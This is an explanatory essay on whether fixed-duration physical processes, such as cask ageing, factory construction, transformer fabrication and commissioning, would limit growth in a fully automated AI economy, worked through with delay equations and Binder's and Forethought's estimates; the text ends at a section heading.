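# Physical processes that take a fixed time, and whether they would slow an AI-driven economy

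## What a serial-time requirement is

Some production processes take a fixed time no matter how many people or machines work on them. For example, *The Scotch Whisky Regulations 2009* require the age on a bottle to be that of the youngest spirit in it, so a distiller who wants to sell twelve-year-old Scotch has to fill a cask and wait twelve years. Filling ten times as many casks each year increases yearly output tenfold, but only after twelve years.

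The example involves both serial time and throughput, which are easy to confuse. Serial time is the elapsed time a process needs from start to finish, however many workers, machines or parallel copies are available. Throughput is how much the process produces per day or per year. A distillery that fills a thousand casks every year sells nothing for twelve years, then empties a thousand casks every year after that, with twelve vintages in the warehouse at once. Staggering the starts this way can deliver almost any throughput, given enough casks and warehouse space. Once the pipeline is full, no customer has to wait, although the serial time is still twelve years.

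Lead time, the time from order to delivery, includes queues, permits and idle shifts as well as the work itself, though people often quote it as if it showed how long a thing takes to make. By Little's law, a result from queueing theory, the average time an order spends in a system equals the number of orders in the system divided by the rate at which they leave. Subtracting the time spent on the work shows how much of the lead time is queue. A firm with 600 open orders for large machines that ships 50 a month has an average lead time of 600 / 50 = 12 months. If each machine spends only two months in the workshop, the other ten months are queue, and more workshops would remove them. The same law gives the distillery's stock of 12,000 casks, from 1,000 casks a year aged for 12 years, but there the whole wait is serial time and a second warehouse would not shorten it.

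A fixed production time does little to slow the wider economy if the product is only consumed. If demand for aged whisky began doubling every year, drinkers would go short or drink something else, and steel mills would carry on as before. But if every machine tool needed a part that had to age for twelve years, each generation of machines would have to wait twelve years for its parts before it could help build the next.

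The second kind of case matters to an argument about artificial intelligence. Several researchers have asked what would happen under full automation, when AI systems and robots could do every task in production without human labour. Such an economy could use its mines, factories, machines, robots, chips and power supplies to build more of the same. This whole chain of production is the replication loop. It need not contain any single machine that copies itself. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, treats self-copying robots as unlikely and describes a set of factories that make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until the set as a whole can reproduce.

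If such a loop could double in a year, a process that goes unnoticed today might limit the pace of the whole economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the general point that when technology progresses faster, anything that doesn't speed up with it becomes slower by comparison. The paper applies this mainly to human deliberation and institutions, but it also holds for physical processes such as ageing in casks.

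### How fast the loop might grow

Whether a wait is long depends on what else happens in the meantime, so the growth estimates come first.

Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to reach their starting estimate that robots and other machinery could double in about a year with present physical technology. One compares the value of a factory with the value of what it makes. In 2022, US manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value with about $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note has "billions", evidently a slip), so making as much capital again would take roughly two years. If new capital went to work immediately, the stock would grow at a rate of 2.6 / 5.4 = 0.48 a year and double in about 1.4 years. Complex factories often take more than a year to build and robot labour costs something, which would lengthen the doubling time, but automated plants could run day and night, and capable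 AI management might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. After adjusting for these factors, Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

Their other route asks how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the average pace would produce about $240,000 of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought regards this as too simple. A robot's present price includes only a small share of the factory's cost, which is spread over perhaps ten years, and that share would be ten times larger if the factory had to pay for itself in one. A five-month doubling would also require building new factories within weeks, which today takes one to two years. Adjusting for both problems, and then for the savings from cheap AI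 labour, brings the estimate back to about a year. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this route, and their appendix ends with a more cautious estimate than their main text, giving doubling times "on the order of a few years". The time needed to build a factory, a candidate for serial time, is already part of the reason the estimate rises from months to a year.

Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. One rough estimate based on these rates is that the shortest possible doubling time for very advanced machinery is days or weeks.

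Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, has done the more detailed calculation. Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, starts from US input-output tables, government accounts of what each industry buys from every other. To the tables, which cover 398 industries, he adds the equipment and buildings that each industry holds and the rate at which they wear out. When an economy consumes nothing and reinvests everything, its books have to balance like this:

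output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out capital + g × capital needed for that output

Each term stands for a list with one entry per industry, and g is the growth rate, which is the same for all of them. Only one value of g satisfies the equation with positive output in every industry. This is the maximum growth rate, also called the von Neumann growth rate, and the doubling time is 0.693 divided by it. For example, if an economy had a single industry in which a dollar of machinery yielded 56 cents' worth of additional machinery a year, after all inputs and wear, it would grow at 0.56 a year and double in 1.2 years.

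Binder also gets 0.56 for the real tables at today's operating hours, with robots at $30,000 each and computing hardware replacing every worker. Round-the-clock operation with realistic maintenance raises this to 0.79, a doubling time of about ten and a half months. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy at today's hours still doubles in 2.1 years. Allowing for costlier mining, costlier energy and construction delays lengthens the round-the-clock doubling time to about 1.2 years. Binder also ran a coarser calculation, with free labour, for 18 industrial countries. Excluding two outliers with faulty data, he found an average doubling time of 1.3 years, so the result does not seem to be specific to American accounts.

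These rates assume that the economy already has the fastest-growing mix of industries. Machinery makes up about 1% of US output today and would make up 17% in that mix. A later summary, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026), therefore models the transition separately. Binder finds that electricity generation, which is already large and needs a lot of capital to expand, would take about four years to double the first time and about two more to double again. He also finds that the economy would double every 20 months if people reinvested half its output and consumed the rest.

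These numbers agree, but they are not independent, since Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with the idea behind their first route. The numbers also describe what machinery could do if everyone concerned set out to multiply it. The person who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's analyses show such growth to be possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. That seems fair, but it matters little here because the question of serial time is conditional: if an economy could otherwise double in a year, a few months or a few weeks, would some unavoidable wait prevent it?

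### Brakes of other kinds

Plenty of things could slow an automated economy without being serial-time requirements, and arguments about slow processes often slide into arguments about these.

Resource scarcity is a different constraint from a serial-time requirement. Scarcity gets worse as more is extracted, while a serial time is as long for the first unit as for the millionth and would remain even if every ore were free. Binder thinks minerals would not slow growth much, since mining is only about 1% of output and even large cost increases there would have little effect. He makes an exception for oil, because he expects cheap reserves to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would then push doubling times closer to two years than to one. Davidson and Hadshar also expect that resources won't limit growth,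 but in a footnote to *The Industrial Explosion* they base this mostly on the historical record of substitution and better mining, and call for more research.

Starting with the wrong mix of industries also delays growth, by several years in Binder's model, but only once. After the machine-tool plants and power stations exist, the economy grows at the faster rate, whereas a serial-time requirement in the loop delays every round of building.

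Governments can impose a wait of any length through regulation, and they can later lift it. Binder expects that rules would slow the build-out without stopping it, because a state or country that refused the robots would lose factories and profits to other places. That is a forecast about politics, and whether it is right has no bearing on how long production itself takes. The wait for a twelve-year-old Scotch whisky is partly chemical and partly legal. British law requires at least three years in oak before a spirit can be called Scotch, and the labelling rules define what "twelve years old" means. A chemist who reproduced the flavour in a week could not legally sell the drink under that name.

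Machines might never learn to do some tasks. Binder replies that people freed from all other work could do them. If humans still had to handle one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, so the shortage would be delayed for less time than the reply suggests. The reply also depends on his guess that someone would have automated the remaining tasks by then. In any case, more people would relieve a shortage of workers, but they would not shorten the wait for a cask to mature.

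Payback time is another quantity measured in units of time that is not a serial time. The fourth part of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* defines it as how long an industry's equipment must run to produce enough to replace itself, including everything that went into it indirectly. Each industry's payback time sets an upper limit on how fast the whole economy can grow. If a crew of robots could build a power plant in an afternoon, its serial time would be an afternoon, but it would still hold growth back badly if it had to run for three years to produce enough to replace itself.

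### Four conditions

A slow process has to meet all of the following conditions before it can hold back an automated economy.

1. The replication loop needs its product. Whisky fails here at once. So do babysitting and singing, two of Binder's examples of work that people may want to keep for themselves: they could become very expensive relative to manufactured goods without delaying a single factory.

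2. Its serial time is long compared with the doubling time. While a six-month process runs, an economy that doubles every twenty years grows by less than 2%. One that doubles every year grows by 41%, and one that doubles every three weeks grows about four-hundredfold. The same process can therefore be harmless at one speed of growth and decisive at another.

3. Nothing faster will do instead. The substitute may be a quicker way to make the same thing, or a different thing that does the same job less well but soon enough. Forethought attaches a similar proviso to its own estimates: some type of physical capital might improve too slowly and hold up the rest, but only if no alternative to it improves faster.

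4. Its product makes up a large share of what the loop must build, or else nobody can stockpile it. Builders who know what they will need can do as the distiller does and start extra batches early, at the price of having more material tied up in unfinished work. For a twelve-year process in an economy that doubles annually the price is absurd, since the casks filled today would have to serve an economy 4,096 times as large. For a one-month process it is about 6% more batches, and if the product is a small part of all capital hardly anyone would notice. Binder, posting as djbinder, gave an answer of this sort about computer chips: they are a small fraction of the capital required, and the industry could make up for long lead times by producing more. The answer works for goods that keep and that someone can specify in advance. It does not work where the next item depends on how the last one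 turned out, because then there is nothing to start early.

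## How a delay slows compound growth

If a bank credited each month's interest six months late, a saver would also lose the interest that the late interest would have earned. Growth slows in a similar way when an economy reinvests its output but there is a delay before each new machine can help make others. Forethought gives the longer time lag of robots building robots as one reason to expect industrial growth to be slower than the burst of AI progress that would come before it. How much a delay slows growth depends on how long it is, how fast the economy would grow without it, and how much of the economy's capital it affects.

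### The delay equation

Suppose an economy has one kind of capital, say a general-purpose machine, and reinvests everything it makes. Let K(t) be the number of machines in service at time t, and let a be the number of new machines each one makes per year, after replacing those that wear out. If new machines started work immediately, K(t) would grow at the rate a.

Now suppose there is a lag τ between the work of making a machine and the day it enters service. The machines that enter service today are then the output of the smaller stock that existed τ years ago:

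dK/dt = a × K(t − τ)

The left-hand side is the rate at which the stock is growing. If the stock grows steadily at a rate g, it was smaller τ years ago by a factor of exp(gτ), and the equation becomes

g = a × exp(−gτ)

Here g appears on both sides, because faster growth makes any given delay more costly, which in turn holds growth back. Trial and error will find the answer. So will the Lambert function W, where W(x) is the number that gives x when multiplied by its own exponential. In that notation g = W(aτ)/τ. For a lag of six months (τ = 0.5) the results are:

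| New machines per machine per year (a) | Doubling time without the lag | Growth rate with the lag | Doubling time with the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 months | 0.70 | 11.8 months |
| 10 | 25 days | 2.65 | 3.1 months |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 5.7 | 44 days |

An economy growing at 0.70 a year becomes 1.42 times as large in six months, and 1/1.42 is 0.70, which matches the growth rate in the first row.

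A six-month lag therefore slows growth modestly in the first row and drastically in the last, where the economy takes about seventeen times as long to double as it would without the lag. The more effective remedy also differs. When a = 1, doubling the productivity of the machines raises growth from 0.70 to 1.13, while halving the lag raises it only to 0.82. When a = 100, doubling productivity raises growth from 5.7 to 6.8, while halving the lag raises it to 9.4. The better choice changes at gτ = 1, where the economy doubles in about 70% of the lag, or about four months for a six-month lag. Shortening the lag helps more than raising productivity only when the economy grows faster than that.

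In this model, no lag sets an absolute ceiling on growth, however long it is. Raising productivity, a, from 100 to 1,000 lifts the growth rate from 5.7 to about 9.3, and another factor of ten lifts it to about 13. The growth rate rises roughly with the logarithm of productivity, so each further increase of the same size requires multiplying productivity again. Anyone who claims that a six-month process makes it impossible to double in a month therefore also needs an argument about how productive machines can be.

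Turning the equation around gives the size of that requirement:

a = g × exp(gτ)

The factor exp(gτ) is the amount by which the economy grows during the wait. If T is the doubling time, it equals 2 raised to the power τ/T. To double in a time T despite the delay, machines have to be more productive by this factor than they would have to be without the delay:

| Delay | To double in a year | To double in three months | To double in three weeks |
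|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.26 |
| One month | 1.06 | 1.26 | 2.7 |
| Six months | 1.4 | 4 | about 400 |
| Two years | 4 | 256 | about 27 billion |

A delay of a week hardly matters in any column. A delay of two years is tolerable for an economy that doubles every year, but in the last column it is prohibitive for any machine anyone could plausibly build. People can reasonably disagree about the middle of the table, because a fourfold gain in productivity would be hard to achieve but nothing in physics obviously forbids it.

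### Doubling faster than the delay

A stock of machines can double in less time than it takes to make one machine, provided each machine can start several others at once. Suppose a machine takes 90 days to make, and each working machine starts eight new ones at a time. One machine becomes nine after 90 days and 81 after 180. Growing ninefold amounts to 3.17 doublings, so the stock doubles about every 28 days on average. The stock would jump every 90 days if all the machines were started together, but it would grow smoothly if the starts were staggered.

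Rat populations can also double in less time than a newborn takes to reproduce. They double in six weeks, even though a newborn needs more than two months to mature and bear a litter, because the litters are large. Demographers calculate a population's growth rate with the Euler-Lotka equation. For each age, they multiply the chance of surviving to that age by the number of offspring born to a parent of that age, then by exp(−g × age). The growth rate is the value of g for which these products add up to 1.

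The 90-day machines fit this equation. None dies, and each has eight offspring at 90 days, eight more at 180 days, and so on. The population is 9 times larger after 90 days and 81 times larger after 180, so the sum is 8 × (1/9 + 1/81 + 1/729 + ...) = 8 × 1/8 = 1. The delay equation is also a special case, in which machines produce nothing until age τ and then produce offspring at a constant rate a forever.

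Growth speeds up less and less as each machine starts more new ones at a time. If each machine started 80 others instead of eight, the doubling time would fall from 28 days to 14. For the number of machines to double in a week with the same 90-day wait, each would have to start about 7,400.

The demographic equation also shows that the average lag can be a poor guide to growth. Suppose the lag still averages six months, but the same fraction of the unfinished machines enters service every day, so that some start work within days and others take years. The growth rate is then 0.73 when a = 1, slightly above the 0.70 for a fixed lag. When a = 10 it is 3.6 instead of 2.65, and when a = 100 it is 13 instead of 5.7. Machines finished early start building more machines at once, and in a fast-growing economy those machines and the ones they build in turn soon outnumber the rest. An average taken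 from many projects can therefore exaggerate how much delays slow growth, and the shortest achievable time is the better measure. Early finishers only help, though, if they can work by themselves, and a factory missing one of its 100 essential parts makes nothing until that part arrives.

### A slow part in a fast economy

Like that last part, most real candidates for a serial-time limit affect a small share of the capital that the economy needs. The figures below are illustrative calculations and don't come from any published study.

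Suppose that a share s of capital, by value, has a lag τ and the rest enters service immediately. To grow at a rate g, the economy must spend g × (1 − s) per unit of capital on the quick part. For the slow part, it must start today what it will need after the delay, when everything will be exp(gτ) times as large. Together these outlays have to equal what a unit of capital produces:

g × [(1 − s) + s × exp(gτ)] = a

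When s = 1, the formula reduces to the delay equation. It assumes that factories need the slow item in a fixed ratio to everything else, however expensive the waiting makes it. It also assumes that producers know in advance what they will need and can start making enough of it early.

If an item makes up 2% of capital and takes a year to produce, the delay lowers the growth rate by about 3% when a = 1, from 1 to 0.97. When a = 10, it lowers the rate by about 58%, from 10 to 4.2, and the doubling time rises from 25 days to 60. At this slower rate, the economy still grows 69-fold during the year's wait, so it has to start producing 69 times as much of the item as it can use today. The item therefore takes up well over half of all investment, even though it makes up only 2% of finished capital.

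A delayed item that makes up a small share of capital therefore has little effect on growth only while the economy grows slowly enough. If the item makes up 2% of capital, it absorbs half of all investment, and cuts growth to about half, once the economy doubles 5.6 times during the wait. With a one-year wait, that happens at a doubling time of about 65 days. An item that makes up a thousandth of capital has the same effect after ten doublings, or at a doubling time of about 37 days. With the same wait, neither item would matter much if the economy doubled every year, but both would if it doubled every three weeks, unless somebody found a way around them.

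Replacing a slow input can be worthwhile even if the substitute is much more expensive. Suppose that, in the economy with a = 10, engineers could replace the slow 2% with something that costs ten times as much but is available immediately. The growth rate would rise from 4.2 to about 8.5, and the economy would double in 30 days instead of 60. Any substitute less than 69 times as expensive would be better than waiting. Assuming fixed proportions is reasonable for an item that has no substitute, but for most materials and parts it overstates the effect of the delay.

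### Delays in economic theory

Economists put delays of this kind into their models long before anyone applied them to automated factories, mostly to explain booms and slumps. Kalecki (1935), in *A Macrodynamic Theory of Business Cycles*, built a model around the time between a decision to invest and the completed investment. *Kalecki's Distribution Cycle*, a short history on a Vassar College website, explains that the model produced cycles by combining continuous change with a fixed time step. The cycles arise because firms order equipment while business is good, the equipment arrives after conditions have changed, and firms then cut their orders too far.

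The length of the delay can determine whether such cycles last. *Exogenous Versus Endogenous for Chaotic Business Cycles* (2015) contains a later model that combines Kalecki's delay with a theory of the economist Nicholas Kaldor. In the paper's version, the economy settles down after a disturbance if the delay is shorter than 5.4 units of time, and keeps oscillating if it is longer. The growth equation above has no such threshold. Starting with many machines at the same stage of completion produces waves, as a baby boom produces later booms, but the waves shrink relative to the growing total.

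Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the idea its usual name in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations* (1982). They begin by noting that wine takes time to make, as economists have long known, and that ships and factories do too. In their model, an investment project takes a year, and firms spend a quarter of its cost every three months. Random changes in productivity affect how many projects firms start, and the unfinished projects carry the effects into later quarters. Kydland and Prescott used the model to account for fluctuations in the American economy after the Second World War.

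These economists had little reason to worry about the effect on long-run growth, because in an economy that grows by 3% a year, a one-year delay raises the effective cost of capital by only about 3%. Growth theorists did study the question later. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (Fabbri, Faggian and colleagues, 2025) discusses a model that Mauro Bambi developed in 2008, in which output is a constant multiple of the capital that existed a fixed time earlier. If people consumed nothing and capital never wore out, this model would reduce to the delay equation above. The equation is therefore standard economics, but the growth rates used in the debate over automated economies are unusually high.

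### Binder's estimate for the whole economy

Real economies have hundreds of industries with different delays. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* extends the input-output calculation to cover them. Binder multiplies the amount of each new capital good that the balance requires by exp(gτ), where τ is the delay for that good. If the economy grows at 0.8 a year and a building takes two years to become useful, the economy will be about five times larger by then, so builders have to start about five times as many buildings as the economy could use now.

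The calculation is circular, as in the simple equation, because the growth rate depends on the multipliers and the multipliers depend on the growth rate. Binder guesses a rate, computes the multipliers, solves the balance for a new rate, and repeats until the answer stops changing. This method double-counts slightly, because today's capital costs already include the cost of waiting at ordinary interest rates. At 5% interest, for example, a two-year delay makes capital about 10% more expensive. A strict calculation would use only the amount by which the growth rate exceeds the interest rate. Binder regards the difference as negligible at these speeds, and ignoring it makes the delays look slightly worse than they are.

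Binder uses one delay for structures, which make up about 49% of the capital requirement by value, and another for all other goods. The table gives the resulting annual growth rates, assuming round-the-clock operation with realistic maintenance. These rates come from the edition of 9 May 2026, for which Binder revised the assumptions about robots and computing. Figures elsewhere in the series differ slightly.

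| Equipment lag | No structure lag | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.10 year | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

A two-year lag for structures cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49 per year, which lengthens the doubling time from about ten and a half months to seventeen. This is a large drop, but the economy would still grow far faster than any economy has before. Together, the delays reduce growth by less than the sum of their separate effects. A six-month equipment lag lowers the growth rate by 0.15 if structures have no lag, but by only 0.03 if they have a two-year lag, because a delay reduces growth less when the economy is already growing more slowly.

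The share formula comes close to these results without any industry detail. With a = 0.79 and half the capital delayed by two years, it gives a growth rate of about 0.46, compared with 0.49 in Binder's full calculation. It can therefore give a rough estimate of how delays would affect a faster economy. If machines were productive enough for the economy to double every 25 days without delays, a two-year lag on half its capital would lengthen the doubling time to about six months, and a six-month lag would lengthen it to about eleven weeks. Binder heads this part of the analysis "Construction lags do not prevent rapid growth", and his numbers support that for doubling times near a year. They don't show that the same delays would be harmless to an economy that could otherwise double in weeks.

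Binder's results suggest that the same lags remove a larger share of growth when the economy is growing faster. His summary assumes average lags of one month for equipment and six months for structures, and applies them after allowing for costlier mining and energy. At today's operating hours, the lags reduce the growth rate from 0.51 to 0.45, or by 12%. With round-the-clock operation and realistic maintenance, they reduce it from 0.70 to 0.59, or by 16%. If every machine ran all 168 hours of the week, they would reduce it from 1.20 to 0.95, or by 21%.

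Binder takes the effective lags in the table to be roughly half the construction time, because builders spend the money gradually. If a factory takes six months to build and the spending is spread evenly, the first materials sit idle for six months and the last for almost no time, so the average piece of capital waits about three months. The two-year column therefore corresponds to structures that take about four years to build, and the six-month lag in the summary to a year of building. Binder thinks robot crews could plausibly finish structures in three to six months, a judgement that depends on evidence about actual building projects.

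The usual approximation treats all spending as if it waited half the construction time, which works well at moderate growth rates but badly at high ones. For an even flow of spending, the exact multiplier is the average of exp(gx) over every waiting time x from zero to the full construction period, where g is the growth rate. Materials bought early raise that average the most because the economy grows the most before the project is finished. For a six-month project in an economy that doubles every year, both methods give about 1.2. If the economy doubles every three months, the approximation gives 2 and the exact figure is about 2.2. If it doubles every three weeks, the approximation gives 20 and the exact figure is about 67.

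Builders in such an economy would have good reason to put up a cheap shell first and install the expensive equipment in the last few days. The delay would then slow growth less, even if the project still took six months. This doesn't help with commissioning, the work of bringing a finished plant up to normal output, because the whole plant is already in place and all of it is held up. At moderate growth rates, a month of commissioning therefore slows growth about as much as two extra months of construction.

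## Building factories and heavy equipment

A buyer who orders a large transformer or a new factory today may wait years for it. If all of that wait were serial time, it would slow an economy that could otherwise double every year, and it would keep any economy from doubling in weeks.

A lead time can include waiting for the maker to have a free slot, waiting for permits, nights and weekends when no one is working, and jobs that one crew does one after another but several crews could do at once. More capacity would remove the queue, governments could waive the permits, and robots could work all night in larger crews. Only the remaining time is serial, because it consists of steps that have to follow one another, such as pouring a foundation before standing a frame on it.

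### Why transformers take years to arrive

Transformers change the voltage of electricity on its way from the power station to the user. An automated economy would need large ones for its power stations and big factories, so they are part of the replication loop.

American buyers used to wait months for a power transformer. By 2024 the wait was two to four years, according to *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report by NIAC, the council that advises the US president on infrastructure, and one American plant quoted five years. A survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in the second quarter of 2025 found average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the step-up units that connect power stations to the grid, Power Magazine reported. The head of Hitachi Energy, the largest maker, spoke of waits of up to 40 months in an interview for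 S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026). PwC analysts put the longest waits at four years, pv magazine USA reported in May 2026, and the Department of Energy's *Distribution Transformer Webinar Text Alternative* gives three to four years for the largest units.

Binder estimates that fabricating a power transformer takes about three months, or 13 weeks. If that is right, nine-tenths of the average 128-week lead time goes to something else. Some of it is design work and waiting for steel and copper, but the history of lead times suggests that most of it is time spent waiting in the order queue. Wood Mackenzie's average, which NIAC quotes, rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024. Winding coils and stacking a steel core can hardly take 70 weeks longer than it did three years earlier. The 2021 average of 50 weeks is therefore a generous upper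 limit on the serial time, even with human crews working ordinary hours. Fastmarkets' *US construction slowed by difficulties to source electrical steel* quotes an industry letter that puts pre-shortage lead times at two to four months, but that figure covers transformers of every size, including the small ones that serve a few houses.

The queue for transformers began when makers slowed production during the pandemic because they expected demand to fall, and demand then rose steeply, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. Wood Mackenzie estimated that the American supply of power transformers would fall 30% short in 2025. If customers order 100 units a year and plants build 70, the backlog grows by 30 units a year, which adds about 22 weeks to the wait. Waits grew by about 23 weeks a year between 2021 and 2024, but the close match is probably luck, because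 they have grown more slowly since.

Transformer makers could shorten the queue by building more plants, but they have been cautious. "Nobody wants to overinvest," Hitachi Energy's Andreas Schierenbeck told Semafor, and his company adds capacity only when it has customers to back it. Some technology companies now accept standard units instead of custom ones, which should save design time. Neither caution about investment nor custom design would hold back an economy whose planners knew they would need twice as many transformers next year.

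*The Universal Bottleneck* (Saville, 2026) gives a more pessimistic answer. Theo Saville, an engineer who heads CloudNC, imagines a separate mobilisation for each physical shortage facing the AI industry, each on the scale of the Manhattan Project, with 125,000 workers and no regulatory friction. He concludes that transformer capacity would still need three to four years and gas turbines four to five. These seem to be estimates of how long it takes to enlarge the industry. They can't be the time needed to make a transformer, because Saville gives today's lead time as 128 to 160 weeks, or about three years at most, and the mobilisation wouldn't lengthen the wait.

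Some of Saville's reasons would disappear under full automation. People need years to learn to wind coils or machine parts to tolerance, but once a robot's software can do it, every new robot can run a copy. In other reasons, Saville confuses the time it takes to make one part with the rate at which parts can be made. A turbine blade grown as a single crystal takes 48 to 72 hours to solidify, and nobody can speed that up. But a foundry with a hundred furnaces can cast a hundred times as many blades as a foundry with one, and even if the economy doubled every three weeks, everything else would grow by only about 10% in those three days.

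Saville's best reason is that new foundries spend two to three years reducing their rejection rates. He doesn't explain how that time is spent, and a foundry that copied every setting from a working one might avoid much of the delay. Even so, a delay in commissioning is harder to dismiss than one caused by a queue.

### The critical path of a factory

Planners of a building project list every task, how long it takes, and which tasks have to finish before it can start. The chain of dependent tasks that takes the longest is called the critical path, and the project cannot take less time than that chain. Speeding up a task that isn't on the critical path does not make the project finish sooner.

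A large part of most projects happens before anyone digs. In a brief on energy projects, EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, lists permits, financing, contracts, land and water rights and a grid connection among the early stages, with construction, testing and start-up coming later. Much of the early work is negotiation and paperwork. The physical part might look like the following schedule, in weeks, for a factory whose numbers are invented for illustration:

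| Step | Built entirely on site | With prefabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Levelling, drainage and piling | 6 | 6 |
| Foundations | 8 | 8 |
| Frame | 8 | 3 |
| Roof and walls | 6 | 2 |
| Electricity, water and ventilation | 10 | 3 |
| Installing equipment | 8 | 4 |
| Commissioning | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 56 | 36 |

Prefabrication takes work off the critical path. While the site crew spends 14 weeks on groundwork and foundations, other workers make frame sections, wall panels and blocks of ready-connected pipework in a workshop. The site crew then only has to lift these into place and join them. Groundwork and foundations still have to be done on site, though, and commissioning has to wait until the plant is built. Together, these three stages make up 43% of the schedule in the first column and two-thirds in the second.

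Working day and night shortens the schedule further. A crew on a 40-hour week leaves the site idle for 128 of the week's 168 hours. Continuous work speeds up digging, lifting and wiring, but it speeds up concrete work less, because concrete hardens at the same rate whether or not anyone is working.

Much of the time needed to build a factory seems to go into equipping it. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) found that a new factory in China takes six to nine months at best and usually ten to twelve, while most Western countries need two years or more. Converting an existing American car plant to a new product takes six to ten months. Ford needed eight to ten months to switch a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles, even though the building was already there. If fitting out a production line takes that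 long, putting up the building faster won't help much. This compares new factories in China with conversions in the United States, so it is only suggestive, but it fits Denain and Rivière's view that setting up the line matters more than constructing the building.

### The price of speed

Paying extra to finish a project sooner is called crashing the schedule. A planner starts with whichever task on the critical path is cheapest to shorten. Once that path is no longer than other chains of tasks, the planner has to pay to shorten several chains for each further day saved. Overtime also costs more per hour, and crowded crews get in each other's way.

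These costs led Forethought to doubt a five-month doubling time for robots. Davidson and Hadshar say that building factories in weeks instead of one to two years would be a 50-fold speed-up. They expect very large cost penalties at such speeds, and think that reaching them at all would probably take significant technological progress.

The figure of 50 seems too high. It implies finishing each factory in one or two weeks, which is faster than an economy doubling every five months requires. If a factory took five months to build, the economy would double during construction, so machines would have to be at most twice as productive as they would need to be without the delay. If spending were spread evenly over the five months, the factor would be about 1.4. Cutting construction time from one or two years to five months means building two to five times faster. Few Western builders come close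 to that pace today, so the objection still has some force, but the required speed-up is a tenth or less of the stated figure.

Fast growth also raises the premium builders should be willing to pay to finish sooner. For capital bought at the start of a project, that premium can be as large as the economy's growth in the time saved. Saving six months is worth paying up to 41% more if the economy doubles every year, four times as much if it doubles every three months, and about 400 times as much if it doubles every three weeks. Most of these premiums would make no sense for a company that borrows at 5%.

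Wages make up a good part of the premium for building faster today, because a compressed schedule requires overtime and paying specialists while they wait for their turn. Binder estimates that robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage. Rushing would still tie up capital in idle robots and waste material through mistakes.

### What the record builds counted

Tesla took eight months to get from groundbreaking to trial production at its Shanghai car factory, according to Denain and Rivière. A figure of 168 days is also quoted for this plant. That would be five and a half months in calendar days, but nearly eight months in working days at five a week, which would match. The eight months exclude any negotiation, land purchase and design before groundbreaking, as well as the later increase to full output. Tesla was also already making the same model in California,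 so it had a production line to copy.

American shipyards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of one standard design, during the Second World War. The first ones took about eight months each, and the average later fell to about six weeks. The fastest was the *Robert E. Peary*, which a California yard launched in November 1942 less than five days after laying the keel and completed about three days later. Those times exclude the work of assembling large sections of the ship beforehand and the time other factories spent making the steel and the engine. The yard staged the build as a demonstration and did not keep up the pace.

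Houses have been built even faster. *How to Build a House in One Day* (Vernon 2023) describes a contest in the early 1980s in which workers built a standard timber-framed house in under three hours, up to code and with no parts prefabricated elsewhere. Professionals from every trade had spent months designing the house and planning the work, and many of the workers stood watching until it was their turn to work for a few minutes.

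Vernon's figures also help explain why ordinary houses take so long. A modern house takes 1,500 to 5,000 hours of labour. If a 3,000-hour house takes six months of 40-hour weeks, fewer than three people are on site on average during working hours. A hundred robots working without a break could put in the same hours in little more than a day. Vernon doubts that anyone would routinely build a house in three hours, because so much simultaneous work leaves no room for error. When carpenters work in order, each can cut the next piece to fit a warped board or a wrong measurement. Spreading the job over a full day would cut the number of workers needed at once by a factor of eight or more and leave some room for these adjustments.

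These records are all faster than normal. A Chinese factory usually takes about one and a half times as long as the best time. The later average for Liberty ships was more than five times the record, because the record was a stunt. The six-week average is better evidence because yards reached it repeatedly, but like the record, it excludes time spent on prefabrication.

On the other hand, human crews set all these records, and nothing suggests that they reached a physical limit. The preparation that makes a record possible is also mostly thinking. Months of planning are too expensive for one house, but an AI system could plan once and reuse the plan for thousands of identical factories, much as the Liberty yards repeated one design.

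Wartime production gives some idea of how fast a whole industry can keep growing. Denain and Rivière found that after mobilisation, American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year and output of tanks 4.5-fold, doubling about every eight months and every five and a half months respectively. But manufacturers achieved this partly by converting car factories. The United States had to build its synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, which took four years even with government money and wartime urgency.

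How quickly factories need to be built depends on how fast the economy grows. If builders spread their spending evenly, waiting will not double a factory's effective cost unless construction takes more than about 1.8 doubling times. In an economy that doubles every year, that limit is 22 months, so even a two-year Western project nearly meets it. In an economy that doubles every three months, the limit is about five and a half months, slightly less than the best Chinese projects take now. In an economy that doubles every three weeks, the limit is less than six weeks, far less time than anyone has taken to build a car factory.

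### Binder's delays for each industry

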